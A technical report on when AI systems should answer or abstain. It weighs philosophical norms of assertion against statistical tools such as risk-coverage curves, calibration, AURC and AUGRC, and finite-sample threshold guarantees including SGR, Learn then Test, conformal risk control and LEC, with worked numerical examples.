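An error ceiling is further from the certainty norm because it limits the average error across answers. A system that gives 1,000 answers and has to keep selective risk on them at or below 1% can get up to 10 wrong.

| Questions | Answers given | Chance of error for each | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
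| All | 1,000 | 1% on average | 10 |

The system meets the ceiling exactly, because the easy answers again offset the hard ones. Williamson's and Stanley's norms apply to each assertion separately, so nine hundred safer statements would not excuse a human expert who made those hundred while aware that each had a one in eleven chance of being wrong.

Withholding answers on the hundred hard cases would lower the risk to 0.1%, avoiding about nine errors but also losing about 91 correct answers. An engineer could reasonably choose to answer those cases anyway. The risk ceiling permits that choice, so it can't express a norm that forbids the nine errors.

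If the risk were spread evenly, so that each of the 1,000 answers had exactly a 1% chance of being false, the system would also satisfy translation (a) with t = 0.99. About ten answers would still be false, and if the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were true would be roughly one in 23,000. Because knowledge and certainty both require truth, anyone who sets the ceiling at 1% accepts in advance that some of the system's statements will violate both norms, without knowing which.

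A risk ceiling of zero would remove false answers but still allow lucky guesses. It expresses a truth norm, under which a speaker should assert only what is true. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists this norm among the weaker rivals to Williamson's proposal.

### Translation (c): confidence 1 − δ that selective risk is at most r*

Because a designer can only estimate selective risk, a more careful target adds a second number, the confidence 1 − δ that the true risk is at most r*. With r* = 1% and δ = 5%, this means that if many designers each drew a random fitting set and applied the same procedure, at least 95% of them would end up with a threshold whose true risk was 1% or less. (How to obtain such a bound is a matter for the section on finite-sample guarantees.)

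This guarantee is somewhat like knowing that one knows, since it adds to a low error rate an assurance that the rate really is low. That is why it sounds like more than a good test score. But the designer has this assurance, and it concerns a procedure applied to a class of questions. In the philosophers' case, the speaker has assurance about the particular claim she is making. The 95% is how often the procedure would pick an acceptable threshold, not the probability that any particular answer is correct. The system in the table above could carry this guarantee while still answering all its hard questions.

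One of Vollet's examples shows why it matters whose information counts. The audience of a televised poker game can see every hand, but the players can't. A player bets confidently on a hand that is in fact the best, and a viewer remarks that the player can't be sure of it. What the viewers know doesn't make it certain for the player. A designer with a guarantee is in a weaker position than the viewers, because she knows, in effect, that bets of this sort nearly always win, but she hasn't seen the cards.

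The lottery shows the gap most clearly. If every holder in the million-ticket draw asks a program about her ticket and it always answers, "Your ticket lost," exactly one answer is wrong. The designer can be certain of this error rate without a fitting set, so δ is zero. But each holder learns nothing about her own ticket that she couldn't have worked out from the number sold. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to change their mind to anyone who thinks a holder shouldn't flatly say "it lost."

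A regress like Vollet's also arises here. The guarantee holds only if the new questions are exchangeable with those in the fitting set, and confidence that they are needs support from outside that set.

### What thresholds can still claim

Thresholds can still be a useful guide to assertion, and the context-sensitive version of the certainty norm fits them better than the lottery example suggests. Stanley's norm requires a speaker's confidence and justification to reach the level needed to count as "certain" in her context. Beddor adds that this level plausibly rises with the seriousness of an error, just as a knife that counts as clean for chopping vegetables may not count as clean for surgery. The correctness threshold also rises with the error penalty, so setting the penalty separately for each use roughly models a standard that shifts with the stakes.

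The threshold stops matching the norm when stakes are low. Stanley, Vollet and Beddor all hold that certainty requires at least being in a position to know, so their standard can't fall below that however little is at stake. A threshold of 0.5 lets through answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. Following the norm would therefore require setting a minimum for t and keeping to it even where errors do almost no harm. On Beddor's account, a newly raised possibility can also change the standard while the harm from an error stays the same, and a penalty for errors doesn't capture that change.

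A rule can also serve a norm without defining it. A legal limit on blood alcohol doesn't define fitness to drive, since some drivers below the limit are unfit and some above it are fit. But police can measure blood alcohol, and the limit keeps many unfit drivers off the road. A probability threshold might be defended in the same way, with the lottery as a known and contested exception. Olsson and Vallinder (2013), in *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks*, offer some support. They simulated a community of inquirers debating whether a proposition was true, and looked for the probability threshold for assertion that best served the group's grasp of the truth. Requiring certainty was optimal in the limit of inquiry and communication, but a lower threshold did better in less idealised cases. That result concerns what benefits a group, so a defender of the certainty norm could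 accept it without conceding anything about what a single speaker is entitled to say.

When Beddor's shopper can no longer take it for granted that the store is open, it may still be certain that the store is very likely open, and that is often reason enough to drive there. A system could likewise say that its answer is "99% likely" instead of asserting it outright. The certainty norm would then apply to the claim about likelihood, which labelled examples can help support, and the user would have to decide whether 99% is enough for her purpose.

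## Drawing the risk-coverage curve and reading a miscalibrated score

A claim like "99% likely" is no more reliable than the labelled examples that support it, and the same is true of a threshold. A tester can check either one by running the system on questions with known answers and drawing its risk-coverage curve.

### From labelled examples to a curve

The work starts with a fitting set of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Neural networks often get nearly all their training images right, so a curve drawn from those images would show almost no risk at any coverage. The system answers each example and attaches a score. The tester marks each answer right or wrong and sorts the answers from the highest score to the lowest. If eᵢ is 1 when the i-th answer in this order is wrong and 0 when it is right, the error rate among the first k answers is

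R_k = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k.

Plotting R_k against the coverage k/N, for every k from 1 to N, gives the curve.

Tied scores can distort the curve because a threshold accepts either all the answers with a given score or none of them. Suppose the top 20 answers are all correct and the next 40 all have a score of 0.90, with 8 of them wrong. A threshold can stop after 20 answers, at zero risk, or after 60, at 13.3%. If the file lists the correct answers in the tied group first, the plotted curve shows 52 answers at zero risk, which no threshold can achieve. *ShiftGuard* instead averages over all possible orders of the tied group. At 40 answers, the expected number of errors is 4, so the plotted risk is 10%. A system can match that figure only by answering a random half of the tied questions. Adding a tiny random amount to each score, as Rabanser and Papernot suggest, has the same effect.

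A tester with few labelled examples may use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests each part on a model trained on the rest. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) recalibrates each of its five models separately, so a score of 0.9 can mean different things from different models. Sorting all the answers into one list mixes these scales, and the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average area under the five separate curves. The paper bases its conclusions on the separate curves.

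The last step is to mark the threshold that best meets the chosen target, which may be an error ceiling, a coverage floor or an error penalty. If the target is an error ceiling, the tester should also leave a margin for chance variation in the measured error.

### The noise at low coverage

A point on the curve estimated from k answers has a standard error of roughly √(R(1 − R)/k), where R is the true risk. With 1,000 examples and a true risk of 5%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point at 50% coverage (500 answers) and about 3 points at 5% coverage (50 answers).

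Near-certain accuracy targets require very strict thresholds, so they fall at the low-coverage end of the curve. Fifty correct answers out of fifty are weak evidence that a system meets such a target, because a system with a true error rate of 1% would get all fifty right about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would do so about 8% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, it takes 299 answers to bring the chance of a perfect run below 5%. At 5% coverage, that means labelling about 6,000 examples.

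Testers often draw uncertainty bands with the bootstrap. They draw N examples from the fitting set with replacement, recompute the curve, repeat this a few hundred times and shade the middle 95% of the risks at each coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), on separating a classifier's uncertainty by class, uses 200 resamples for its intervals. But the bootstrap can only reuse errors that the fitting set contains. If the top 50 answers are all correct, almost every resampled curve also starts at zero risk, so the band has zero width at the lowest coverages, where the fewest examples support the estimate. The exact bounds in the next section avoid this problem.

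Coverage is uncertain too. According to Rabanser and Papernot, a threshold chosen on m examples to give coverage c will miss that coverage on new data by an amount on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m). For 50% coverage and 1,000 examples, this is about 1.6 percentage points.

### Scores for classifiers

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as class probabilities. The simplest confidence score is the largest probability, called the maximum class probability. Another score, the margin, is the largest probability minus the second largest.

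These scores put inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but can order them differently when there are more. Suppose a classifier with five classes gives one image the probabilities 0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0 and 0, and another 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The maximum ranks the first image higher, but the margin ranks the second higher because its top two probabilities differ by 0.30 rather than 0.05.

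An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. A tester can average their probabilities and take the highest average, or measure how much the networks disagree.

In published comparisons, the maximum class probability is a strong baseline. It clearly beat the dropout-based score in Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet test, and Rabanser and Papernot cite a large 2023 study that found it hard to beat. Rabanser and Papernot's five-network average did better, however, as did an average of five fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3, a Google language model, in a small test on multiple-choice questions.

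Ensembles can improve a risk-coverage curve by giving better answers or by ordering them better. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite work suggesting that ensembles help mainly by giving better answers. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether the classifier would be wrong. If the small network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ordering has room to improve. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over ordinary networks' confidence grew as those networks trained, but it had hardly any advantage over the ensemble's confidence. Averaging therefore seems to improve the ordering too.

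The evidence on the margin is mixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, compared a predictor's raw score with its margin. In a task that links terms in medical text to database entries, the margin did better over the whole curve, but the raw score did better by 8.2 percentage points at the single operating point tested. The paper describes that gap as unresolved.

### When 0.95 means 80%

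Suppose a system answers 1,000 labelled questions and uses only four scores.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Coverage at this threshold | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 98% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 50% | 12.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60% | 80% | 23% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 40% | 100% | 30.4% |

A user who wants at most 5% error and reads the scores as probabilities will set the threshold at 0.95, expecting every accepted answer to have at least a 95% chance of being correct. The actual risk at that threshold is 12.8%, more than twice the limit. A user who chooses the threshold from the observed outcomes will set it at 0.99 and get 2% risk at 20% coverage.

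Under an error penalty, taking the scores literally can turn a gain into a loss. With L = 9, the correctness threshold is 0.9, and someone who takes the scores literally again accepts the top 500 answers. Of these, 436 are correct and 64 are wrong, which gives 436 − 9 × 64 = −140 points. Accepting only the 200 answers scored 0.99 would have earned 160 points.

Suppose someone recalibrates the scores, so that 0.99 becomes 0.98, 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.80 becomes 0.60 and 0.60 becomes 0.40. As with the squared scores earlier, the curve stays the same, but the fitted threshold must move from 0.99 to 0.98. If a supplier recalibrates a model without telling its customers, a threshold left at 0.99 will reject every answer.

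### Repairing the scale

With logits z and a constant T, temperature scaling gives class j the probability

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

A value of T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The tester picks the T that best fits the labelled outcomes. Because T is the only constant to adjust, the correction may work at one score and fail at another. If the system in the table has two classes, T = 2.12 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.80, but it also lowers 0.99 to 0.90, although 98% of those answers are right. With a correctness threshold of 0.95, the system would then withhold its best answers.

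In a model with three or more classes, temperature can also reorder the inputs. In a three-class example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, their maximum probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. The order changes because raising the temperature increases the combined probability of the other two classes more for the first input than for the second. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, though they cite other work in which temperature scaling improved the order slightly. Either way, the tester should fix the temperature before drawing the curve.

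Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the scores with a step function that never decreases. Wherever a higher-scored group of answers did worse than the group just below it, the method merges the two and gives them their joint success rate. On the ten answers from the start of this report, it merges the correct answer at 0.66 with the error at 0.74, giving both 0.5, and the correct answers at 0.80 and 0.86 with the error at 0.90, giving all three 0.67. The two lowest answers get 0, and the highest get 1, a success rate based on only three answers.

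Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties, so only four of the ten thresholds remain, at 30%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage. All four points lie on the old curve, so Rabanser and Papernot are almost right to class it among the methods that leave the curve unchanged. They warn more strongly against histogram binning, which gives every score within a range the same value. If the ranges are wide, the choice among the answers in one range is effectively random.

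### Errors among the highest scores

Rescaling cannot help when too many of the highest-scoring answers are wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 answers, the 100 with the highest scores include 10 errors, the next 400 include 8, and the remaining 500 include 50. Selective risk is then 10% after 100 answers, 3.6% after 500 and 6.8% after all 1,000. If the errors are spread evenly within each group, the curve never goes below 3.6%, so no threshold can meet a 3% risk limit. The middle 400 answers have a risk of 2%, but any threshold low enough to include them also includes the 100 above them.

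Isotonic regression would merge the top 500 answers and give them all a score of 0.964. The scores would be calibrated on these examples, but still no threshold would meet the risk ceiling. A different score that ranked the 100 troublesome answers below the other 400 would meet the ceiling at 40% coverage.

Errors of this kind can also come from the labels. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, looked at the most confident errors of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Only four of its 446 test errors fell within the first 27% of coverage, but four errors in about 2,700 answers is a rate of 0.15%, which would exceed a ceiling of 0.1%. Those four images were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label. Anyone with a very strict target should therefore check the most confident errors by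 hand before attributing them to the model.

Fisch and colleagues address unreliable confidence differently, by training a second model to select the inputs on which the first model's probabilities match real frequencies, while keeping coverage above a chosen minimum. In their tests on images and lung cancer risk, this reduced a measure of calibration error by 18–25% compared with simpler selection methods, such as selecting by confidence. The selected predictions need not be more accurate. In their example, the system can still make a prediction for a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer, provided that it reports 30%. This helps users who read the probability and decide for themselves, but it does little for those who see only an answer or "don't know".

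### The distance to the ideal curve

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, called AURC. On N examples it is the average of the running error rates:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

For the ten answers, AURC is 0.189. If the same answers were in perfect order, it would be 0.113. The difference, 0.076, is the excess AURC, which measures how far the real curve lies above the ideal one.

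Rabanser and Papernot traced this distance to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so no model could answer them reliably. A model may be too simple for its task. The score may pick the wrong inputs even when the model's answers are good. A small test sample adds chance variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Finally, training may stop short of the best solution, or the data may change. Rabanser and Papernot proved that the distance at any coverage is at most the sum of the terms for these sources. Since the sum is only an upper limit, it doesn't show exactly how much each source contributes. They also concede that the sources interact. A larger network, for example, often improves both the answers and the order in which the score ranks them.

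Rabanser and Papernot's results with Gemma 3 show how easily a gain in accuracy can be mistaken for better ordering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, excess AURC fell from 0.107 for the model with 4 billion parameters to 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. They conclude that a larger model reduces the gap. But accuracy also rose, from 59.6% to 74.5%, which alone lowers excess AURC. A model with accuracy a that orders its answers at random has an excess AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger. The measured values are 35% and 37% of these. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the measured value is about 35% of the random-order value for both models. The larger model therefore gave more correct answers but seems to have ordered its answers no better.

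Ambiguous questions made a bigger difference. The smaller model's excess AURC was only 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU where people and language models agreed most, but 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Random ordering gives at most about 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the low-agreement questions the score was at best slightly better than chance, and a stricter threshold would do little to lower the error rate among accepted answers.

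### What AURC and AUGRC measure

Traub and colleagues argue that a summary of the whole curve should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. It should also work with any confidence score and any measure of error, and reflect ranking in an easily interpretable way. They found that earlier summaries do not meet all these requirements. AUROC does not measure the classifier's accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, mixes calibration with ranking and works only with scores that are probabilities. Excess AURC was meant to isolate ranking but still depends on accuracy, as in the Gemma results.

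Their main complaint about AURC is that it gives too much weight to confident errors. The reason is that an error near the top of the list raises every running error rate after it, including the early ones with small denominators. Zhou and colleagues worked out the exact weight. If G is the share of inputs with scores no higher than that of a given error, the error counts in AURC with weight

−ln(1 − G).

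An error at the median score has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The weight grows without limit as the percentile approaches 100.

Traub and colleagues propose to count errors as a share of all inputs, W/N, instead of a share of the answers given. They call this quantity generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. Here the weight of an error is simply G, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the median. For a classifier with accuracy a,

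AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the system gets the first wrong and scores it higher than the second. For the ten answers, it is 0.167 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.12. If every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, the first term would be zero and AUGRC would be 0.08.

Two small systems show how the measures differ. Each gives ten answers, two of them wrong. When each system's answers are ranked from highest to lowest score, system A's errors are in second and tenth place, and system B's are in fifth and seventh.

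| Coverage | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both systems have an AUROC of 0.56 and an AUGRC of 0.09. But AURC is 0.20 for A and 0.13 for B, mostly because of the one error near the top of A's list.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. On five of the six, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores. The rankings were stable across 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. In the CIFAR-10 case, the system with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC, because the other system made a few confident errors on those badly labelled images.

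The benchmark shows that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure serves users better. For someone with a certainty-like target, a confident error is the worst kind, and AUGRC gives it little more weight than other errors. That user would do better to use the risk at low coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest something similar when they allow for taking the area under only part of the curve if some risks or coverages are irrelevant. AUGRC also adds nothing to AUROC when two scores belong to the same classifier. *One Score, Two Decisions* points out that *a* is then the same for both scores, so the two measures must rank them identically.

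Zhou and colleagues studied how well a sample estimates the AURC of the whole population. The usual calculation is biased on small samples, but its error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). At that rate, going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes the error about seven times smaller, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. The largest weights are also the least certain. With 1,000 examples, the mean squared error of a weight is about 0.001 at the median and about 0.5 at the 99.9th percentile. An AURC from a small sample can therefore depend heavily on one or two errors among the most confident predictions. Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler substitute from Franc, Prusa and Voracek, which is a lower bound on the sample's AURC. It was well below the population value, and doubling it, as Franc and colleagues had proposed, usually gave too high an estimate.

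### Comparing systems at the same coverage

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) helps to compare scoring methods before anyone has decided how the system will be used. You can't use it to choose a threshold, because it averages over all of them. In the example above, system B has the better AURC. B is the right choice for a user who needs 40% coverage, but a user who needs 90% should choose A, which makes half as many errors at that coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a similar case with real data, where one method did best between 50% and 70% coverage and had the better AURC, but did worse at 80%.

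The coverage range used to compute the area also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about a signal that flags unreliable reasoning by language models. The signal takes only two values, so 221 of 300 answers (73.7%) tied for first place. The original report did not state whether its area covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage. The new study computed both. On one combination of model and test, the original claim held for the shorter range but not for the full curve. With either range, the study's main conclusion was that the claim did not hold in general.

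Curves of this kind do not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while their errors differ in severity. Suppose two medical systems have identical curves, and each makes one confident error and one hesitant error. The first system's confident error is a wrong dose and its hesitant error is a misspelt name, while the second system's are the other way round. A strict threshold that removes the hesitant errors but keeps the confident ones would remove the wrong dose only in the second system.

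When choosing between systems for a particular use, it is better to compare their risks at the same coverage, on the same questions. Comparing them at the same threshold is meaningless if their scores have different scales, and comparing each at its own preferred threshold can mislead. If one system has 5% risk at 50% coverage and another has 8% at 80%, the second may still be better. Raising its threshold until it also answers 50% of the questions would show whether it is. *ShiftGuard* reports risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage for this purpose. If the use has an error ceiling, the systems can instead be compared by their coverage at the same risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* fixes the target risk and reports the coverage each score allows, then checks on separate data that the actual risk stayed within the target.

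## Fixing the threshold with a finite-sample guarantee

If a tester picks the loosest threshold whose observed risk on the measured curve is at or below the error ceiling r*, the true risk will often exceed r*. The observed risk at each threshold depends partly on chance, and a search through many thresholds tends to select one whose observed risk happens to be lower than its true risk.

Suppose a score carries no information, so 10% of answers are wrong at every threshold, and no threshold meets the target of 5%. If the tester picks one threshold beforehand and it accepts 100 labelled answers, it passes, with an observed risk of 5% or lower, about 6% of the time. If the tester instead tries every threshold that accepts between 20 and 100 answers, at least one passes about 45% of the time. Most of that increase comes from the strictest thresholds, since a threshold that accepts 20 answers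 can pass with one error. With no minimum number of answers, at least one threshold passes more than 90% of the time, because the observed risk is zero whenever the highest-scoring answer is correct and the threshold accepts only that answer.

The problem remains even with a good score. If the true risk rises smoothly through 5% as the threshold loosens, then at a threshold just past that point, the observed risk is still at most 5% about half the time. The loosest passing threshold therefore has a true risk above 5% in at least about half of all fitting sets.

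### Inverting the binomial tail

The remedy is to replace the observed risk with an upper bound that allows for luck. Take a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the labels, and suppose it accepts k of the labelled examples, of which e are wrong. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(k, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(k−j) = δ,

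where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true risk is b. At any true risk above b, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ. The bound therefore falls below the true risk in at most a share δ of fitting sets. Statisticians call it the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit.

With 12 errors in 500 accepted answers, the observed risk is 2.4%. At δ = 5%, the upper bound on the true risk is about 3.9%, so this threshold meets a 5% ceiling but not a 3% one.

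### Selection with guaranteed risk

Someone who searches for a threshold computes many such bounds, and each of them could fail. The procedure that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), limits the number of bounds and divides δ among them:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by confidence score.
2. Try the score in the middle of the list as the threshold.
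3. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute the binomial bound. Use δ divided by the number of steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below r*, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one. Repeat until the steps run out.

With 1,000 labelled examples there are ten steps, so a total δ of 5% leaves 0.5% for each. Suppose the target is 5%.

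| Step | Answers accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 4.8% | looser |
| 2 | 750 | 34 | 4.5% | 6.9% | stricter |
| 3 | 625 | 20 | 3.2% | 5.5% | stricter |

The remaining steps search thresholds that accept between 500 and 625 answers. A tester who relied on observed risk would have accepted the threshold at step 2, and therefore at least 750 answers.

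The binary search works well if the bound falls steadily as the threshold gets stricter. If the bound rises in places, the search can miss a looser threshold that would have met the target. It can also end on a threshold whose bound exceeds the target, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the target if the score ranks answers badly. The procedure returns the bound with the threshold, and the user has to check that the bound meets the target.

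The published proof sketch also has a gap. It gives each trial threshold its share of δ as if that threshold were fixed in advance, but the search uses the same labels to choose the next one. The effect may be small, and a tester can avoid the issue by listing the thresholds beforehand.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence. They used about 5,000 labelled images to fit each threshold for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 25,000 for ImageNet. The last row of the table uses top-5 scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

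| Task and network | Target risk | Coverage on new images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

They reported 38 combinations of task, network and target, and the error on new images never exceeded the bound. The combinations share images, so they provide less evidence than 38 separate trials would. The networks are also long out of date, and a better network would reach the same targets at higher coverage. But the bounds need not be overly conservative, since most measured errors were only slightly below their targets.

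### Learn then Test

The same idea works for other kinds of error and for systems with several thresholds. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list, the hypothesis is that its risk exceeds r*. The evidence against it is a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly r*:

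p = Pr(Bin(k, r*) ≤ e).

The tester certifies a threshold when its p-value is small enough. For a single threshold, requiring p ≤ δ is the same as requiring the binomial bound to be at most r*. With several thresholds, the tester must keep the probability of certifying one or more unsafe thresholds at or below δ.

The simplest way to account for testing several thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds on the list. The tester may then pick any threshold that passes, usually the loosest, without further correction. The list must not depend on the labels used for testing.

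Another method, fixed-sequence testing, tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing it. The tester fixes an order, normally from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this method certified looser settings than Bonferroni did.

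The procedure can stop at the first threshold in the sequence, because a very strict threshold may accept too few examples to pass even without errors. In a test on ImageNet with a 15% target and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 fitting images. At that target, 25 accepted answers can include one error and still pass. Stricter targets require a much looser starting threshold. A tester who doesn't know where to start can begin at several thresholds and divide δ among them.

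### What strict targets cost in labels

If none of the k accepted answers is wrong, the binomial equation becomes (1 − b)^k = δ. To certify a target of r*, the tester therefore needs

k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r*).

At δ = 5%, this is roughly 3/r*.

| Target risk | One threshold chosen in advance | Twenty thresholds, δ divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |
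| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 |

These are the smallest numbers of accepted answers that can pass, and they allow no errors. Certifying a 1% risk at a single threshold takes 473 accepted answers if one is wrong and 628 if two are. A safe system will often fail when tested on only the minimum number. If the true risk is 0.5%, half the target, all 299 answers are correct only 22% of the time. Even at a true risk of 0.1%, about one fitting set in four contains an error and fails.

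Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional answers than lowering the target. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of flawless answers needed for a 1% target from 299 to 688, while reducing the target from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. Testing more thresholds also adds fairly little, since going from 20 candidates to 1,001 raises the number only from 597 to 986. A loose formula can add far more than either extra confidence or extra candidates. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound that ignores how little the error count varies when errors are rare, would require 14,979 flawless answers where the exact binomial requires 299.

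The counts are for accepted answers, so at low coverage the system must process many more questions. But when the threshold is fixed in advance, experts need to label only the accepted answers, because the others don't enter the calculation.

Certifying a risk close to zero takes a very large sample. With 5,000 fitting images, 13 steps and δ = 0.001, the SGR procedure needs at least 943 accepted images to certify 1% risk. It would need more than 9,400 to certify 0.1%, so no threshold in the CIFAR-10 test could have passed, even if the network had made no errors. No number of examples can certify a risk of exactly zero, because the bound after k correct answers, 1 − δ^(1/k), is always above zero.

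The answer key must also have a lower error rate than the target. If one in a thousand of its answers is wrong, a flawless system has about a 95% chance of appearing to make at least one mistake in 2,995 answers. Specifying "99.99% certain" therefore requires about 30,000 labels with almost no mistakes.

### Why conformal risk control does not apply directly

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels, in return for a guarantee that holds only on average. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), each example has a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and a stricter setting must never increase the loss on any example. The method adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss and takes the loosest setting at which

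(L₁ + … + L_n + B) / (n + 1)

is within the limit. The expected loss on a new example is then within the limit too, if all the examples are exchangeable. To see why, imagine choosing the setting with the new example's real loss in place of the imaginary one. That choice treats all n + 1 examples alike, so the expected loss on the new one is within the limit. The method's actual choice is at least as strict, and a stricter setting cannot increase the loss.

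The last step fails for selective risk because a stricter threshold can raise the risk by withholding correct answers, as the table of ten answers showed. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without the monotone condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets.

Conformal risk control can still be used if the target is instead generalized risk, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, because this share never rises when the threshold gets stricter. But this guarantee is weaker. If 1% of all questions get a wrong answer and the system answers only 10% of questions, one in ten of its answers is wrong.

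*Conformal Risk Control* also suggests making each loss monotone by replacing it with the largest loss at any stricter setting. This works well only if the loss was already nearly monotone. For selective risk it makes the method useless, because correct answers no longer offset errors, so a single accepted error is enough to exceed the risk limit.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on stability instead of monotonicity. Its guarantees apply to any loss, including one for selective image classification, and are tighter when the procedure's result depends less on any one example. They bound the risk by the target plus an allowance for instability. If the system answers only one question in ten, an allowance of 0.5 percentage points on a loss averaged over all questions can add 5 points to the selective risk.

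### Linear Expectation Constraints and a counterexample

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, short for Linear Expectation Constraints, proposed a simpler rule for language models. It puts the error budget described earlier into one formula. If S is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 for an error, selective risk is at most r* exactly when

E[(E − r*) · S] ≤ 0,

where the outer E[…] means the expected value. Each accepted correct answer contributes −r* and each accepted error 1 − r*. LEC takes the loosest threshold at which these contributions add up to −1 or less on the fitting set. In other words, the errors plus one imaginary error must not exceed r* times the number of accepted answers. Without errors, 100 accepted answers are enough for a 1% target, compared with 299 under the binomial bound.

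The lower requirement lets LEC keep more correct answers. When Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, answered open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA with a 5% target, LEC accepted 71.9% of its correct answers, compared with 62.4% for the exact binomial bound. Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold. These results are averages over 500 random splits of the data. Wang and colleagues also passed the questions that the first model declined to a second model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this gave 1,610 correct answers at a 5% target, compared with 965 for the first, smaller model alone. But the second model alone gave 1,579, so most of the gain came from using a better model.

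LEC's theorem states that selective risk, averaged over fitting sets and new questions, is at most r*. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as LEC, shows that this is false. In its example, questions are ranked from the most to the least confident answer. The top 10% of answers are always correct, the next 10% always wrong, the next 40% always correct and the last 40% always wrong.

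| Coverage | True selective risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |

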